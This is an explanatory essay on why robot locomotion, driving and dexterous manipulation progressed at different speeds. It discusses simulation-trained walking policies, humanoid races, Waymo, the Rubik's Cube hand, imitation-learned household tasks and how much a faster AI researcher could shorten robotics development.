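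### How engineers train a robot to walk

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught a four-legged robot called Minitaur to walk by trial and error on the real machine, using an algorithm designed to need few attempts.

Most researchers train in simulation instead. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, by running 4,096 simulated copies of it at once on one graphics processor. Training repeated this loop:

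1. Each robot's policy receives its speed, its tilt, the positions and speeds of its joints, its own last command and the height of the ground at 108 points around it.
2. The policy, which starts out knowing nothing about walking, chooses a target position for every joint.
3. The simulator works out what happens over the next fiftieth of a second, and the reward function scores the result.
4. After 24 such steps, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that movements that led to higher scores become more likely.

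The reward had nine parts. The most important one compared the robot's speed with the commanded speed. If the two differed by *e* metres per second, the robot earned points in proportion to exp(−*e*²/0.25), which is 1 for a perfect match, 0.37 for an error of half a metre per second, and 0.02 for an error of one metre per second. A robot that stood still when commanded to walk briskly therefore earned almost nothing from this part.

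Other parts of the reward subtracted points for bouncing, tipping, jerky movements and knocking the knees against things. If the robot's body hit the ground, the attempt ended, so it could earn no more points. Nothing in the reward described how to walk, but the policy still settled on a trot. It sometimes dragged a leg, and the researchers had to adjust the reward until it moved well enough to try on the real robot.

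The terrain got harder as the robots improved. A robot that crossed its patch of stairs moved on to taller steps, which ranged from 5 to 20 centimetres, and a robot that covered less than half the required distance moved back to easier terrain. Without easier terrain to start on, most early attempts would have ended in falls from which the policy learned very little.

A simulator is never exactly right, so Rudin and colleagues kept the policy from depending on its details. They gave each robot a different amount of friction with the ground, added errors to the sensor readings and shoved the robots every ten seconds. A real floor is likely to fall between the most slippery and the grippiest ground the policy has learned to walk on. Engineers often vary the robot's mass for the same reason. Rudin and colleagues didn't, but their method also worked, after retraining, on a simulated ANYmal carrying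 an arm that made it about 20% heavier.

Their figures show how much practice the policy had:

- 4,096 robots taking 24 steps each gives 98,304 steps per adjustment of the network.
- 1,500 adjustments make about 147 million steps.
- At 50 steps a second, that is 2.95 million seconds, or about 819 hours. One robot would need 34 days without a break.
- The training took less than 20 minutes, so the simulator produced experience roughly 2,500 times as fast as a single real robot could.

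Each simulated robot practised for only 12 minutes, but they all contributed to the same policy.

A colt, which walks within hours of birth, is far more efficient than this. If the brain inherits a good starting point for walking, as Zador argues, the policy clearly had nothing like it. But the researchers could make up for that with practice that was very easy to generate, and they had their result in 20 minutes. Comparable policies had previously taken 82 to 120 hours to train. The researchers could also try again straight away if they disliked the result.

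The policy then ran on the real ANYmal with no further training and walked up and down stairs. It was less reliable than in the simulator, mainly because the robot's laser-based map of the ground was imperfect, so the researchers limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second. In the simulator it had climbed 20-centimetre steps almost every time, but the researchers didn't report a success rate for the real robot. The 20 minutes don't include the time people spent designing the reward or building the simulator.

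### Humanoids on stairs and in races

Two-legged robots took longer. *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (2026) explains that researchers can often train a four-legged robot from scratch to jump gaps and climb obstacles by adjusting the reward, but this works poorly for humanoids because they have to coordinate so many joints at once. Until recently, humanoids that used cameras or depth sensors mostly handled gentler terrain, such as stairs and low platforms.

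*Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, December 2025) reports a conversation in which Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, explained why robot videos can mislead. He showed a robot skipping along a pavement and pointed out that it was touching nothing but the ground. To climb stairs or pick up a bottle, he said, a person uses vision to keep correcting their movements. A backflip is the same motion each time, so a robot can rehearse it on a flat floor and hardly needs to see anything, although it looks harder because few people can do one.

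The part about stairs soon looked out of date. *FastStair* (2026), published the following month, describes outdoor tests of a full-sized humanoid called Oli. The robot used its view of the stairs to place its feet, which Pathak had said was difficult. It climbed 33 stairs at the Canton Tower in Guangzhou in 12 seconds, reaching 1.65 metres per second near the top. At high speed it began taking the stairs two at a time, which nobody had programmed it to do.

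*Hiking in the Wild* (2026) counted a trial as a success if the robot reached the end of the course and stopped without falling. The robot ran at up to 2.5 metres per second, stepped onto platforms 32 centimetres high and crossed gaps of 50 centimetres. But it used separate policies for stairs, platforms and running, and had to stand still before switching between them. In one trial it stepped on the edge of a stair, slipped and fell.

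By September, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid walking across footholds 20 centimetres wide and along a narrow two-metre beam, using only its own depth sensor (*Echo in the Steps*). They still described agile movement over badly broken ground as an open problem. The developers of these robots chose the terrain and ran the tests themselves, so the results show what a well-prepared robot can do but don't measure how often it would fall in an unfamiliar house.

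The most famous result is from a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2026. A humanoid made by the phone company Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds without remote control, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026). The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but a person controlled it remotely, so the rules added 20% to its time.

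The winner of the first race, a year earlier, took 2 hours and 40 minutes. According to Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, only six of the 21 robots finished that race. *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that operators had to guide the robots the whole way.

The race did measure speed and endurance, but it was also a show, and Honor had built the winning robot for it. The robot had simple blades instead of hands and a liquid-cooling system to stop its motors overheating, so part of the improvement came from hardware rather than a better policy. Only about 40% of the robots ran autonomously, and Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) mentions one that fell over and one that hit a barrier. Running fast along a road is also easier to prepare for than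 walking through a cluttered room.

Four-legged robots have covered longer distances, though not at record speeds. One ran a full marathon in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds on a single battery charge (Krywko, *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*).

### Driving, where the body is simple

A car needs very little dexterity, because it only has to steer, speed up and slow down, and it should touch nothing except the road. Most of the difficulty is in seeing the things around the car and predicting what they will do next.

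Even so, driving took a long time to automate. Waymo, a self-driving company that began at Google, started testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. These rates come from the company's own analysis, but only a very large error could erase the gap.

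The remaining limits are mostly on where the cars can go. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial Waymo service on September 1. The company expands by adding specific districts, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported one such expansion in October. Before Waymo opens in a new city, people drive its cars around to map the streets, whereas a person with a licence can drive in a town they have never visited.

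Robots also face commercial limits, since one that performs a task safely can still be an expensive way to do it. Waymo's cars completed more than 1.5 million rides in California in September, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

Driving probably took longer than walking because its mistakes are much worse. A robot that climbs a staircase nine times out of ten can count as a success in a laboratory, but a taxi that crashed on one trip in ten would be useless. Most of Waymo's long development came after its cars could already drive on ordinary roads.

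### Why these skills gave way

Vision, walking and driving became easier once engineers could readily get experience and score it clearly. For object recognition, millions of photographs were already online, and a label is either right or wrong. For walking, a simulator could produce a month of practice in minutes, and a computer could measure speed and detect falls without a human judge. Driving had no equally good simulator of other people's behaviour, but a company could put cars on the road and record what happened.

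Walking also suits simulation because it involves few kinds of contact. Rudin and colleagues let only the simulated feet, legs and body collide with things, because calculating contacts took up much of the computing time. This worked because ANYmal mostly touches hard ground with four feet. A simulator would need far more detail to reproduce the feel of a hand squeezing a wet sponge.

Walking also tolerates small errors. If a foot lands two centimetres off target, the robot can usually correct itself on the next step, which it practised when it was shoved during training. Robots have more trouble on narrow beams and stair edges, where they have less room for error and must see precisely where to step.

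### Does this refute the evolutionary argument?

The strongest version of Moravec's paradox holds that hundreds of millions of years of selection made skills like walking almost impossible to engineer. Researchers refuted it by training a walking policy in 20 minutes on a graphics processor. They needed a decent simulator, a way to score the policy and many attempts, but no understanding of how a colt's nervous system develops.

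A defender of the paradox can reply that machines haven't fully matched people at either skill, which is a fair objection to the idea that vision is solved. Models that read documents as well as people still lose track of a line that a child could follow, and no robot has shown that it can walk around unfamiliar homes as dependably as an adult. But the gap has changed a lot since the Stanford Cart, and robots now fail on beams and awkward stairs.

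The defender can also point out that computers beat the world chess champion long before they could recognise objects well or run a half-marathon, so the order was right for chess. But the order claim is about research, and machines mastered at least some parts of physical skill before that. Humanoids outran the human record-holder, and driverless cars reported fewer injury crashes than human drivers, before any AI could do all the work of a skilled researcher.

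A weaker version of the argument, close to what Erdil actually claims, still holds. The brain may well have better learning algorithms, or a better starting structure, for its oldest skills. The gap between the colt's few hours and the policy's 34 days is what we would expect if it does, although the colt also develops for months before birth. Engineers got around any such advantage with computing power and data, without showing that it doesn't exist.

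An inherited advantage therefore keeps robots behind only where experience is hard to gather. Needing a thousand times as much practice as an animal hardly matters when a simulator runs thousands of times faster than real life, but it matters enormously when every attempt takes a real robot, a real object and someone to put the object back afterwards. We can't tell from a skill's age how hard it is to practise. Walking is ancient and turned out to be easy for robots to practise, while many modern jobs, such as repairing a boiler, are not.

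## Whether dexterous manipulation is following the same path

It is hard for robots to get enough practice at most work done with the hands. Engineers have tried simulating the practice, as they did for walking, and in 2019 this produced a robot hand that sometimes solved a Rubik's Cube. They have also recorded people doing the work, usually while they control the robot, and trained a policy to copy them. Most of the robots that now fold shirts and spread peanut butter learned from such recordings.

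### Why hands are harder to train than legs

Walking involves few kinds of contact, but a robot making a sandwich has to grip a lid, twist it, let go, pick up a knife, shift it in its hand and press it into soft bread. Each contact lasts only a moment and changes the forces on whatever the robot is holding.

Simulators are bad at modelling dexterous manipulation. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded the package-sorting robot company Ambi Robotics, explains that friction depends on microscopic features of a surface and that objects bend slightly when squeezed. He says both effects are extremely hard to measure and model, and that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

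Cloth poses a different problem. Benjie Holson points out in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that a towel can bunch up in countless ways, while a wooden block can only rest on one of six sides. The robot's hand also blocks the cameras' view of whatever it is holding, often when the robot needs the most precision.

Housework is also hard to score. A simulator can measure walking speed exactly, but the household tests that roboticist Holson set for robots require a T-shirt to end up "tolerably folded" and a window to have no ugly streaks. A person can judge that at a glance, but it's hard to write a formula for it, and harder still to write one that gives sensible partial credit for a half-folded shirt. Without partial credit, a robot learning by trial and error would get no reward until it folded a shirt by accident.

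The goal of walking is much the same everywhere, but each new chore needs its own score and its own simulated objects. Even a good scoring formula for shirts would be no use for washing a pan.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

A Rubik's Cube avoids some of these problems because it is nearly rigid and a computer can check whether a face has turned. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a policy to solve one with a single five-fingered hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to turn them.

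The policy trained entirely in simulation. It started in a single environment, and whenever it did well enough, an algorithm widened the range of conditions. By the end, the cube's weight ranged from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity ranged from just over half to almost one and a half times its real strength. The policy had a memory, so it could infer what kind of cube it had while handling it. In simulated trials, it eventually turned the whole cube over in about four seconds, 1.6 seconds faster than on its first try.

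The best policy trained for several months and accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice. ANYmal's walking policy needed 819 hours, so the cube took more than 100,000 times as much. Akkaya and colleagues then gave each policy ten attempts on the real hand:

| Training and sensing | Half a scramble (15 face turns) | Full scramble (26 face turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, conditions varied by hand | 0% | 0% |
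| Two weeks, conditions varied automatically | 0% | 0% |
| Several months, varied automatically, with sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, using cameras to track the faces | 20% | 0% |

The 20% success rate for a full scramble comes from two successes in ten attempts. But a full scramble here takes 26 turns to solve, the most that any scramble requires, and nearly all need fewer. The policy also worked in conditions it had not been trained on, such as when the robot hand wore a rubber glove, had some of its fingers tied together or was poked with a toy giraffe.

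Turning a plain block is an easier test, but a policy can still do much worse on a real hand than in simulation. A policy trained under manually varied conditions averaged 42.5 successful turns in a row in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. The best policy trained under automatically varied conditions averaged 46.7 and 32. Akkaya and colleagues also retested a policy from an earlier project, and its average on the real hand fell from 18.8 turns to four, presumably because they had since changed the hand and the simulator.

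Simulation can teach a robot some dexterity. But the hand needed an enormous amount of practice to handle one object, in a cage where a motion-capture system tracked its fingertips, and that practice didn't teach it to open a jar. Someone who wanted a household robot would also have to model jars, towels and the other objects it would handle.

### Learning by copying people

Imitation learning needs neither a simulator nor a score. An engineer doesn't need a formula for a well-folded shirt if somebody can operate the robot and fold one. The recordings reflect how real cloth and friction behave, because the robot was handling a real shirt.

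The usual kind of policy is now a vision-language-action model. Engineers build one roughly like this:

1. They start with an AI model trained on text and pictures from the internet. It already has some idea of what a teapot is and what people do with one.
2. They attach a second network that outputs movements.
3. They train the combined model on recordings of many tasks, often from several kinds of robot. The model learns to predict the demonstrator's next short stretch of movement. Engineers call this broad stage pre-training.
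4. For a particular job, they record people doing it through the robot, often hundreds of times, and train the model further on those recordings. This is fine-tuning.
5. They test the robot, see where it fails, and record more demonstrations of those situations.

The last step matters because a robot makes mistakes that its demonstrators didn't. If every recording shows a neat grasp, the model has no example of what to do after knocking a cup over. Reinforcement learning can help at this stage. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops these models, used it in November 2025 to make an existing policy faster and more reliable.

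The company released π0.7 in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model combines one of Google's open language models, which has four billion parameters, with a movement network of 860 million. The training recordings come with a short instruction such as "fold the T-shirt", descriptions of each step, and labels for how fast and how good the demonstration was. These labels let the company train on clumsy or failed attempts instead of throwing them away. While the robot works, another model generates pictures of what the next stage should look like.

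### Holson's Olympics

In September 2025, Holson published 15 household tasks for robots after being disappointed by a competition in which humanoids played sports. He demonstrated the tasks himself and promised medals to the first robots to complete them without remote control, allowing them up to ten times as long as he had taken.

He chose tasks just beyond what a robot could do by copying. He wrote that operators at the time had no good way to feel forces through a robot, could do little with its fingers except open and close them, and were accurate to about one to three centimetres. That was enough for folding towels, but he didn't think it was enough for most of the tasks on his list.

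A tick marks the tasks described as completed in Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), published that December:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door | Self-closing pull door ✓ |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt ✓ | Turn a sock inside out ✓ | Hang up a dress shirt |
| Tools | Clean a window ✓ | Make a peanut butter sandwich ✓ | Use a key ✓ |
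| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog poop bag ✓ | Peel an orange |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter ✓ | Wash peanut butter off its own hand ✓ | Wash a greasy pan ✓ |

That makes ten, though Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an interview with Holson, counts 11, perhaps because it includes an orange that the robot peeled with a tool. The rules didn't allow tools, and Physical Intelligence doesn't count the orange. The robot couldn't do the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

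Physical Intelligence did this by fine-tuning an existing model, with less than nine hours of recordings for most tasks. On average, the robot succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. When the company fine-tuned an ordinary vision and language model that had never trained on robot data, the robot completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way on average. So the hours of sock recordings were enough only because the first model had already learned a lot about handling other things.

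Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take 12 to 18 months, but robots completed nearly all of them within three. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. A 52% success rate would be far too low for a kitchen, and he still expects reliability to take a long time, as it did for Waymo. He warns that a robot that can turn one sock inside out may fail with a different sock, table or lamp.

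Other companies have since claimed some of the remaining medals. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era had a robot peel an orange with its hands, according to GMT8Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Its robot also reportedly beat Physical Intelligence's times by 25% with the key and 30% with the sock. The short news item gives no success rates.

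Holson's second set, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, is much harder. The gold-medal tasks are separating an egg, throwing a yo-yo, putting a cover on a duvet, sorting a poker hand without showing it, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. Other tasks require speed or force that the first set didn't, such as catching a thrown egg and hammering in a nail. A robot allowed ten times as long as Holson took would have 46 minutes to do the duvet. He says current robots have the dexterity of a three-year-old and the patience of a computer.

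Humanoid robots may take a while to learn to hammer nails well. At a robot sports event in August 2026, they set sprint records but struggled with hammering, according to the summary of Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026).

### Trying tasks they hadn't practised

A robot that needs nine hours of demonstrations for every chore doesn't learn the way a person does. Companies are now trying to reduce the demonstrations to minutes per chore, or eliminate them.

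π0.7 folded T-shirts on an industrial two-armed robot 80% of the time, although it had never trained on recordings of that robot folding anything. Physical Intelligence says this matched experienced human operators who were trying the same job on that robot for the first time. That is a useful comparison because the people and the policy were stuck with the same unfamiliar arms.

The result with an air fryer is more mixed. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that π0.7 succeeded in cooking a sweet potato in one 5% of the time by itself and 95% of the time when a person talked it through the steps. This suggests that the robot could already make most of the movements but couldn't reliably choose the right ones without help. Physical Intelligence found only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in its own data, plus some in a public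 dataset. The Decoder noticed that in the public recordings, a robot arm opens the drawer and puts a bottle in it, which is very close to the supposedly new task. The company admits that with so much training data, it can't say for certain which tasks are new.

Another company, Generalist, has reduced the demonstration to between 3 and 12 seconds. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li Yuan, 2026) describes its GEN-1.5 model, released in August. A person performs a task once, using a pair of simple hand-held grippers. The model then attempts it with the objects in new positions, and nobody adjusts its network first. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it could almost do already.

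In another demonstration, researchers taught the robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush and then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana sideways on the table and swept with it. When they gave it a dustpan, it used its other hand to push the blocks onto the pan and tipped them into the bowl.

These are mostly companies' own results on tasks they picked. Exame notes that robotics has no widely accepted standard tests, so outsiders can't easily check the claims or compare models. Figure, a humanoid robot company, answered the Olympics results with videos of its own system, Helix 02, collected in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. Viewers can't tell from a video how many attempts it took.

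Paying customers are a better sign, though a rough one. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes a wheel loader with nobody inside that scoops material into a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah. A small robot maker got an arm to smooth the edges of parts for its own robots after four days of collecting data and retraining. The company says the problems varied, from inside-out clothes to an ingredient that didn't stay in its scoop, but the remedy was usually more demonstrations of the cases that had gone wrong.

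### A 100,000-year shortage of data?

Physical Intelligence accepts the evolutionary explanation for why people find handling objects easy, but it attributes the difficulty for machines to missing data. People write down what they know about calculus, but they don't post instructions for moving your arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone can already do it and can't explain how.

Goldberg has estimated how much is missing:

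- A person would need about 100,000 years to read and look at all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. At 250 words a minute, day and night, that would be around 13 trillion words.
- Robots need video matched with the robot's own movements. The largest such dataset reported when he wrote, in August 2025, held about one year of it.
- Many robots working together had collected that year of data in just under a year. At the same rate, matching the language data would take 100,000 years.

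Goldberg includes the last step as an illustration and doesn't expect the rate to stay the same. Ten thousand robots recording continuously would produce 100,000 years of data in ten years. A robot also may not need as much data on handling objects as a language model needs text. The language model learns law, chemistry and Portuguese from its data, and a robot can start from that model instead of learning what a teapot is from scratch.

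The gap has already shrunk a lot. By April 2026, according to Li Yuan, Generalist had collected more than 500,000 hours (about 57 years) of data for its GEN-1 model. That would cut Goldberg's gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750. But much of the data comes from people handling objects, so it may not all meet his requirement for recordings of a robot's own movements. GEN-1 raised the average success rate on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%.

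Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are very general and recording what they do. Ambi's machines had sorted over 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years of data. They combine learned policies with conventional engineering, and people step in when a machine drops a package, which happens a few times an hour. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but the robots' work does pay for the data collection.

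### Levine's case against substitutes

Using data that already exists or is easy to make would be much cheaper. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of which shows people cooking or folding laundry. But it is hard to recover the exact three-dimensional movement of fingers from flat images.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks the problem is more basic than that. In an essay, he calls three substitutes for real robot data "sporks", after the utensil that is meant to replace a fork and a spoon but isn't very good as either. The substitutes are simulation, videos of people, and hand-held grippers that people use to record their movements.

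Levine's argument is roughly that an engineer using a substitute for real robot data has to decide how it corresponds to the robot, for instance which movement of a human hand matches which movement of a gripper. The robot can then benefit only from behaviour that works in both cases and that the model treats as the same in both. But a more powerful model is better at distinguishing a person's hand from a gripper, so it carries over less of what it learns. The engineer can hide the differences, perhaps by editing the hand out of the video, but this leaves the model less information to learn from. Levine accepts substitutes as an addition to real robot data but objects to using them in its place.

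He reported that, of the many readers who found the essay obvious, about half thought it was obviously right and half thought it was obviously wrong. One reader objected to his comparison with tennis, writing that players develop most of their skill in drills, and that a drill is also a substitute for a match.

The evidence since then is mixed. Simulation was good enough for walking. Physical Intelligence itself reported in December 2025 that the ability to learn robot tasks from videos of people emerges as its models grow, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that bigger models will benefit less. GEN-1.5 learns tasks from demonstrations by a person holding grippers, one of the three substitutes for robot data that Levine calls sporks. On the other hand, the model without robot data failed all of the Olympic tasks, even though it had presumably seen many pictures of objects such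 as sandwiches and keys. Real robot data still seems necessary, but substitutes may be able to make up more of the training data than Levine expected.

### Do robots learn too slowly?

The rival explanation is that robots lack the inherited advantage that Erdil and Zador described. If so, robots should learn slowly even with plenty of data, which roboticists call poor sample efficiency.

Rough arithmetic supports this view. An 18-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 105,000 hours, and she hasn't spent all of them handling things. GEN-1's 500,000 hours are almost five times as many. If robots lacked only hours of experience, GEN-1 should be at least as good with its hands as she is. It has become reliable at simple tasks, but it is still far from matching her.

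A defender of the data explanation can answer that the hours aren't equivalent. The teenager felt everything she touched, and the recordings contain little or no touch data. She also chose what to try next and saw what happened, while GEN-1 mostly trained on other people's choices. This answer is reasonable, but it changes the claim from a shortage of data to a shortage of a particular kind of data, which more recordings like the existing ones might not fix.

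Holson's experience also suggests that robots learn slowly. He says each step towards handling more variety seems to need about ten times as much data. If a robot needs eight hours of data to learn to turn a sock inside out on one table, it might need 80 hours to do it on any table, 800 to do it in any lighting as well, and 8,000 to do it with any sock. A child who has learned to turn one sock inside out doesn't have to relearn it when the lighting changes.

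Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by measuring how much new data a robot needs for a new task as its pre-training grows. Suppose a robot now needs eight hours of demonstrations to learn to turn a sock inside out. If ten times as much varied pre-training cut that to 48 minutes, and another tenfold increase cut it to five minutes, then the robot had lacked experience. If the same increases cut it only to seven hours and then to six and a half, something would be wrong with how the robot learns. The pre-training recordings would need to include touch and come from many homes. Otherwise, a small reduction could just mean that the new data was too similar to the old. The new task would also have to be absent from the pre-training, which Physical Intelligence couldn't guarantee for its air fryer task.

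A second test would keep the data the same and change the learning method. If a new method reached the same success rate from a hundredth of the recordings, the old method must have been wasting most of them. Physical Intelligence credits π0.7's progress mainly to its training recipe, so it seems that changing the method can bring at least some improvement.

So far, the pre-training results mostly support the data explanation. The same few hours of demonstrations did not help a model without robot experience but led to 52% success in a model that had it. GEN-1.5's results from single demonstrations suggest that the amount of data needed for a new task is falling fast, at least for short tasks close to ones the model knows. Neither company has published a curve that would show whether robots will come to learn as efficiently as a child or level off well below that.

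The inherited-design explanation may be the more hopeful one for an AI researcher, because it could invent a better learning method and test it on existing recordings. If the recordings themselves were missing, it would have to obtain them. So the inherited-design explanation, though closest to Moravec's view, doesn't imply a long delay unless the method is very hard to find.

### Does dexterity need touch?

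In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues that companies' efforts to train humanoids on videos of people's hands will fail because most of what makes hands dexterous isn't visible.

His argument starts with the successes of machine learning in speech recognition, image labelling and language. He says each depends on careful preparation of the signal, even though the systems seem to learn from raw data. Speech programs, for example, usually divide sound into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers developed to keep voices understandable. Image networks borrow part of their structure from studies of the visual system in cats and monkeys. Engineers have recorded and transmitted sound and pictures for over a century and know which parts of the signal to keep, but they have no comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

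People also rely heavily on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and others respond to stretching skin. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Brooks concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from being profitable. As he points out, he runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, and some investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are coming.

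Brooks cited a list of 15 tasks by his colleague Holson as an example of what humanoids can't do. A few months later, a robot with no force sensors had done most of them.

The robot did this with cameras on its wrists, close to the fingers. Holson explains that the cameras show the rubber on the fingers deforming when the robot grips something, and the knife bending and the bread squashing when it spreads peanut butter. The policy can learn to judge force from these images. Holson had thought the key and peanut butter tasks would need force sensors, and says this approach works far better than he expected.

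These robots weren't humanoids with fingered hands, so Brooks's prediction about humanoids could still come true. Dexterity without touch is also no use to a business if it remains slow and fails half the time. But the results undermine the argument that robots need touch for a task because people use it.

Brooks's best example has the same weakness. He describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. In the first, she takes seven seconds. Before the second, the researchers numb her fingertips, and she fumbles, drops matches and fails to pick one up from the table. She eventually lights one, taking about four times as long. She still had some sense of touch, because she could feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. But the example shows that someone can lose much of that sense and still do a dexterous task at a speed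 that Holson's rules would accept.

Artificial hands offer similar evidence. Many people who have lost a hand use a split hook, a pair of metal prongs that they open by pulling a cable with their shoulder. The hook has no skin or fingertips, yet practised users can dress themselves, cook and use tools. They can feel some of the grip through the pull of the cable, and they rely heavily on their eyes for the rest.

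The simplest robot grippers, which have two parallel fingers that open and close, date from the mid-1960s and are still the most common kind. A robot learned to spread peanut butter with one by copying demonstrations, all given by people who couldn't feel the bread. Touch isn't essential to this task, since those people could do it without touch.

But cameras help only when there is something to see. When someone finds a key at the bottom of a pocket, the cloth hides both the key and the fingers. Fitting a nut behind a panel, feeding a cable through a wall and telling whether a screw has started to cross its thread also depend on feel. So do some tasks with thin or slippery things, such as separating two pages, where the important movement may be too small for a camera. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, force readings improved Astra's results on tasks that depended on contact, so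 information about force helps, even if a robot can sometimes do without it.

Holson says touch sensors are more expensive and delicate than cameras and much less developed. Some researchers are starting to collect the data Brooks wants. A group at MIT attached a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The robot's fingers move with the wearer's, and the wearer feels resistance at the joints. Sensors on the robot's fingers and palm record the contact. A policy trained on such recordings could learn to recognize a key in a pocket by touch, but someone would first have to wear the glove for a great many hours.

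## How far a faster researcher could shorten robot development

Some work in robotics takes the same amount of time no matter who does it. To record a thousand hours of data with a sensor glove, someone has to wear it for a thousand hours, and nobody knows whether a new finger joint will survive a month of use until it has run for a month. If robotics consists mostly of such work, a researcher-level AI would make slow progress for reasons unrelated to evolution or its own intelligence.

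### Why a brilliant researcher would still need a workshop

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* uses this argument against forecasts in which very capable AI soon "solves" robotics. It accepts that AI researchers could invent better training algorithms for robots, but they would then have to test them. A company can test a new AI researcher entirely on computers, but a robot's policy must eventually be tested on a physical robot. Simulators could reduce this physical testing, but according to the article, they will probably help more with planning and coarse movements than with fine motor control.

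Its other objection is that even with a perfect simulator and the best possible algorithm, today's robots couldn't do everything people do, because their hands are too weak and feel too little. It takes its figures from the newsletter Construction Physics. An average man can lift at least 40 kilograms, 20 in each hand, and a strong man can lift more than 100. The hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kilograms, and the Shadow Dexterous Hand can carry 4.

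These figures come from older hands, so they don't show what a robot hand designed today could do. Robonaut 2 went to the International Space Station in 2011, and the Shadow hand is the kind that OpenAI used for its Rubik's Cube work in 2019. The comparison is also a little unfair to the robots, because a manufacturer's payload rating includes a safety margin and a man's best lift doesn't. Engineers can easily build a strong machine, such as a forklift, but they have trouble building a strong one that is the size of a hand and can also pick up a grape.

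The difficulty comes largely from electric motors. A small motor spins fast but with little force, so a robot's joint usually needs a gearbox to trade speed for force. The gearbox adds weight and makes the joint slower to react. According to Inference Magazine, motors also get worse as they get smaller, which is a particular problem for fingers.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, is paying several groups to find alternatives. One group layers a material with liquid droplets and electrodes, so that a current squeezes the droplets and the stack grips. Another has a rubbery material that contracts like a muscle, but so far only at very high voltages. Others are replacing gearboxes with arrangements of magnets, or developing clutches that let several joints share one gearbox. ARIA also funds three kinds of artificial skin.

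An AI could propose materials for these projects, or work out where to put the sensors in a robot's skin so that the wiring stays manageable. But models of new materials need experimental data, and Inference Magazine doubts that a simulation could replace a month of heavy use. The magazine expects good AI to reduce the number of prototypes without eliminating them.

This seems right for a hand that matches a human hand in every way, but it matters less for a robot that only needs to be very useful. A simple two-fingered gripper was enough for most of Holson's household tasks, and Inference Magazine is arguing against forecasts that robots would do *all* human work.

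### What a hundredfold speed-up would buy

Suppose physical trials take up 60% of a robotics project, and reading, designing, programming and analysing results take up the other 40%. If an AI does everything except the trials a hundred times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.4/100 = 0.604 of its original time, which makes it about 1.7 times as fast. A ten-year project would take just over six years, and even an infinitely fast AI would barely shorten it further, because the trials alone take six years.

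If the trials also become ten times faster, the project takes 0.06 + 0.004 = 0.064 of the original time, so it is about 16 times as fast and the ten years shrink to less than eight months. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. As the rest of a job gets faster, the part you can't speed up comes to account for almost all the time.

| Share of the project spent on trials | Speed-up if only the other work is 100 times faster | Speed-up if trials are also 10 times faster |
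|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 36 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 11 |

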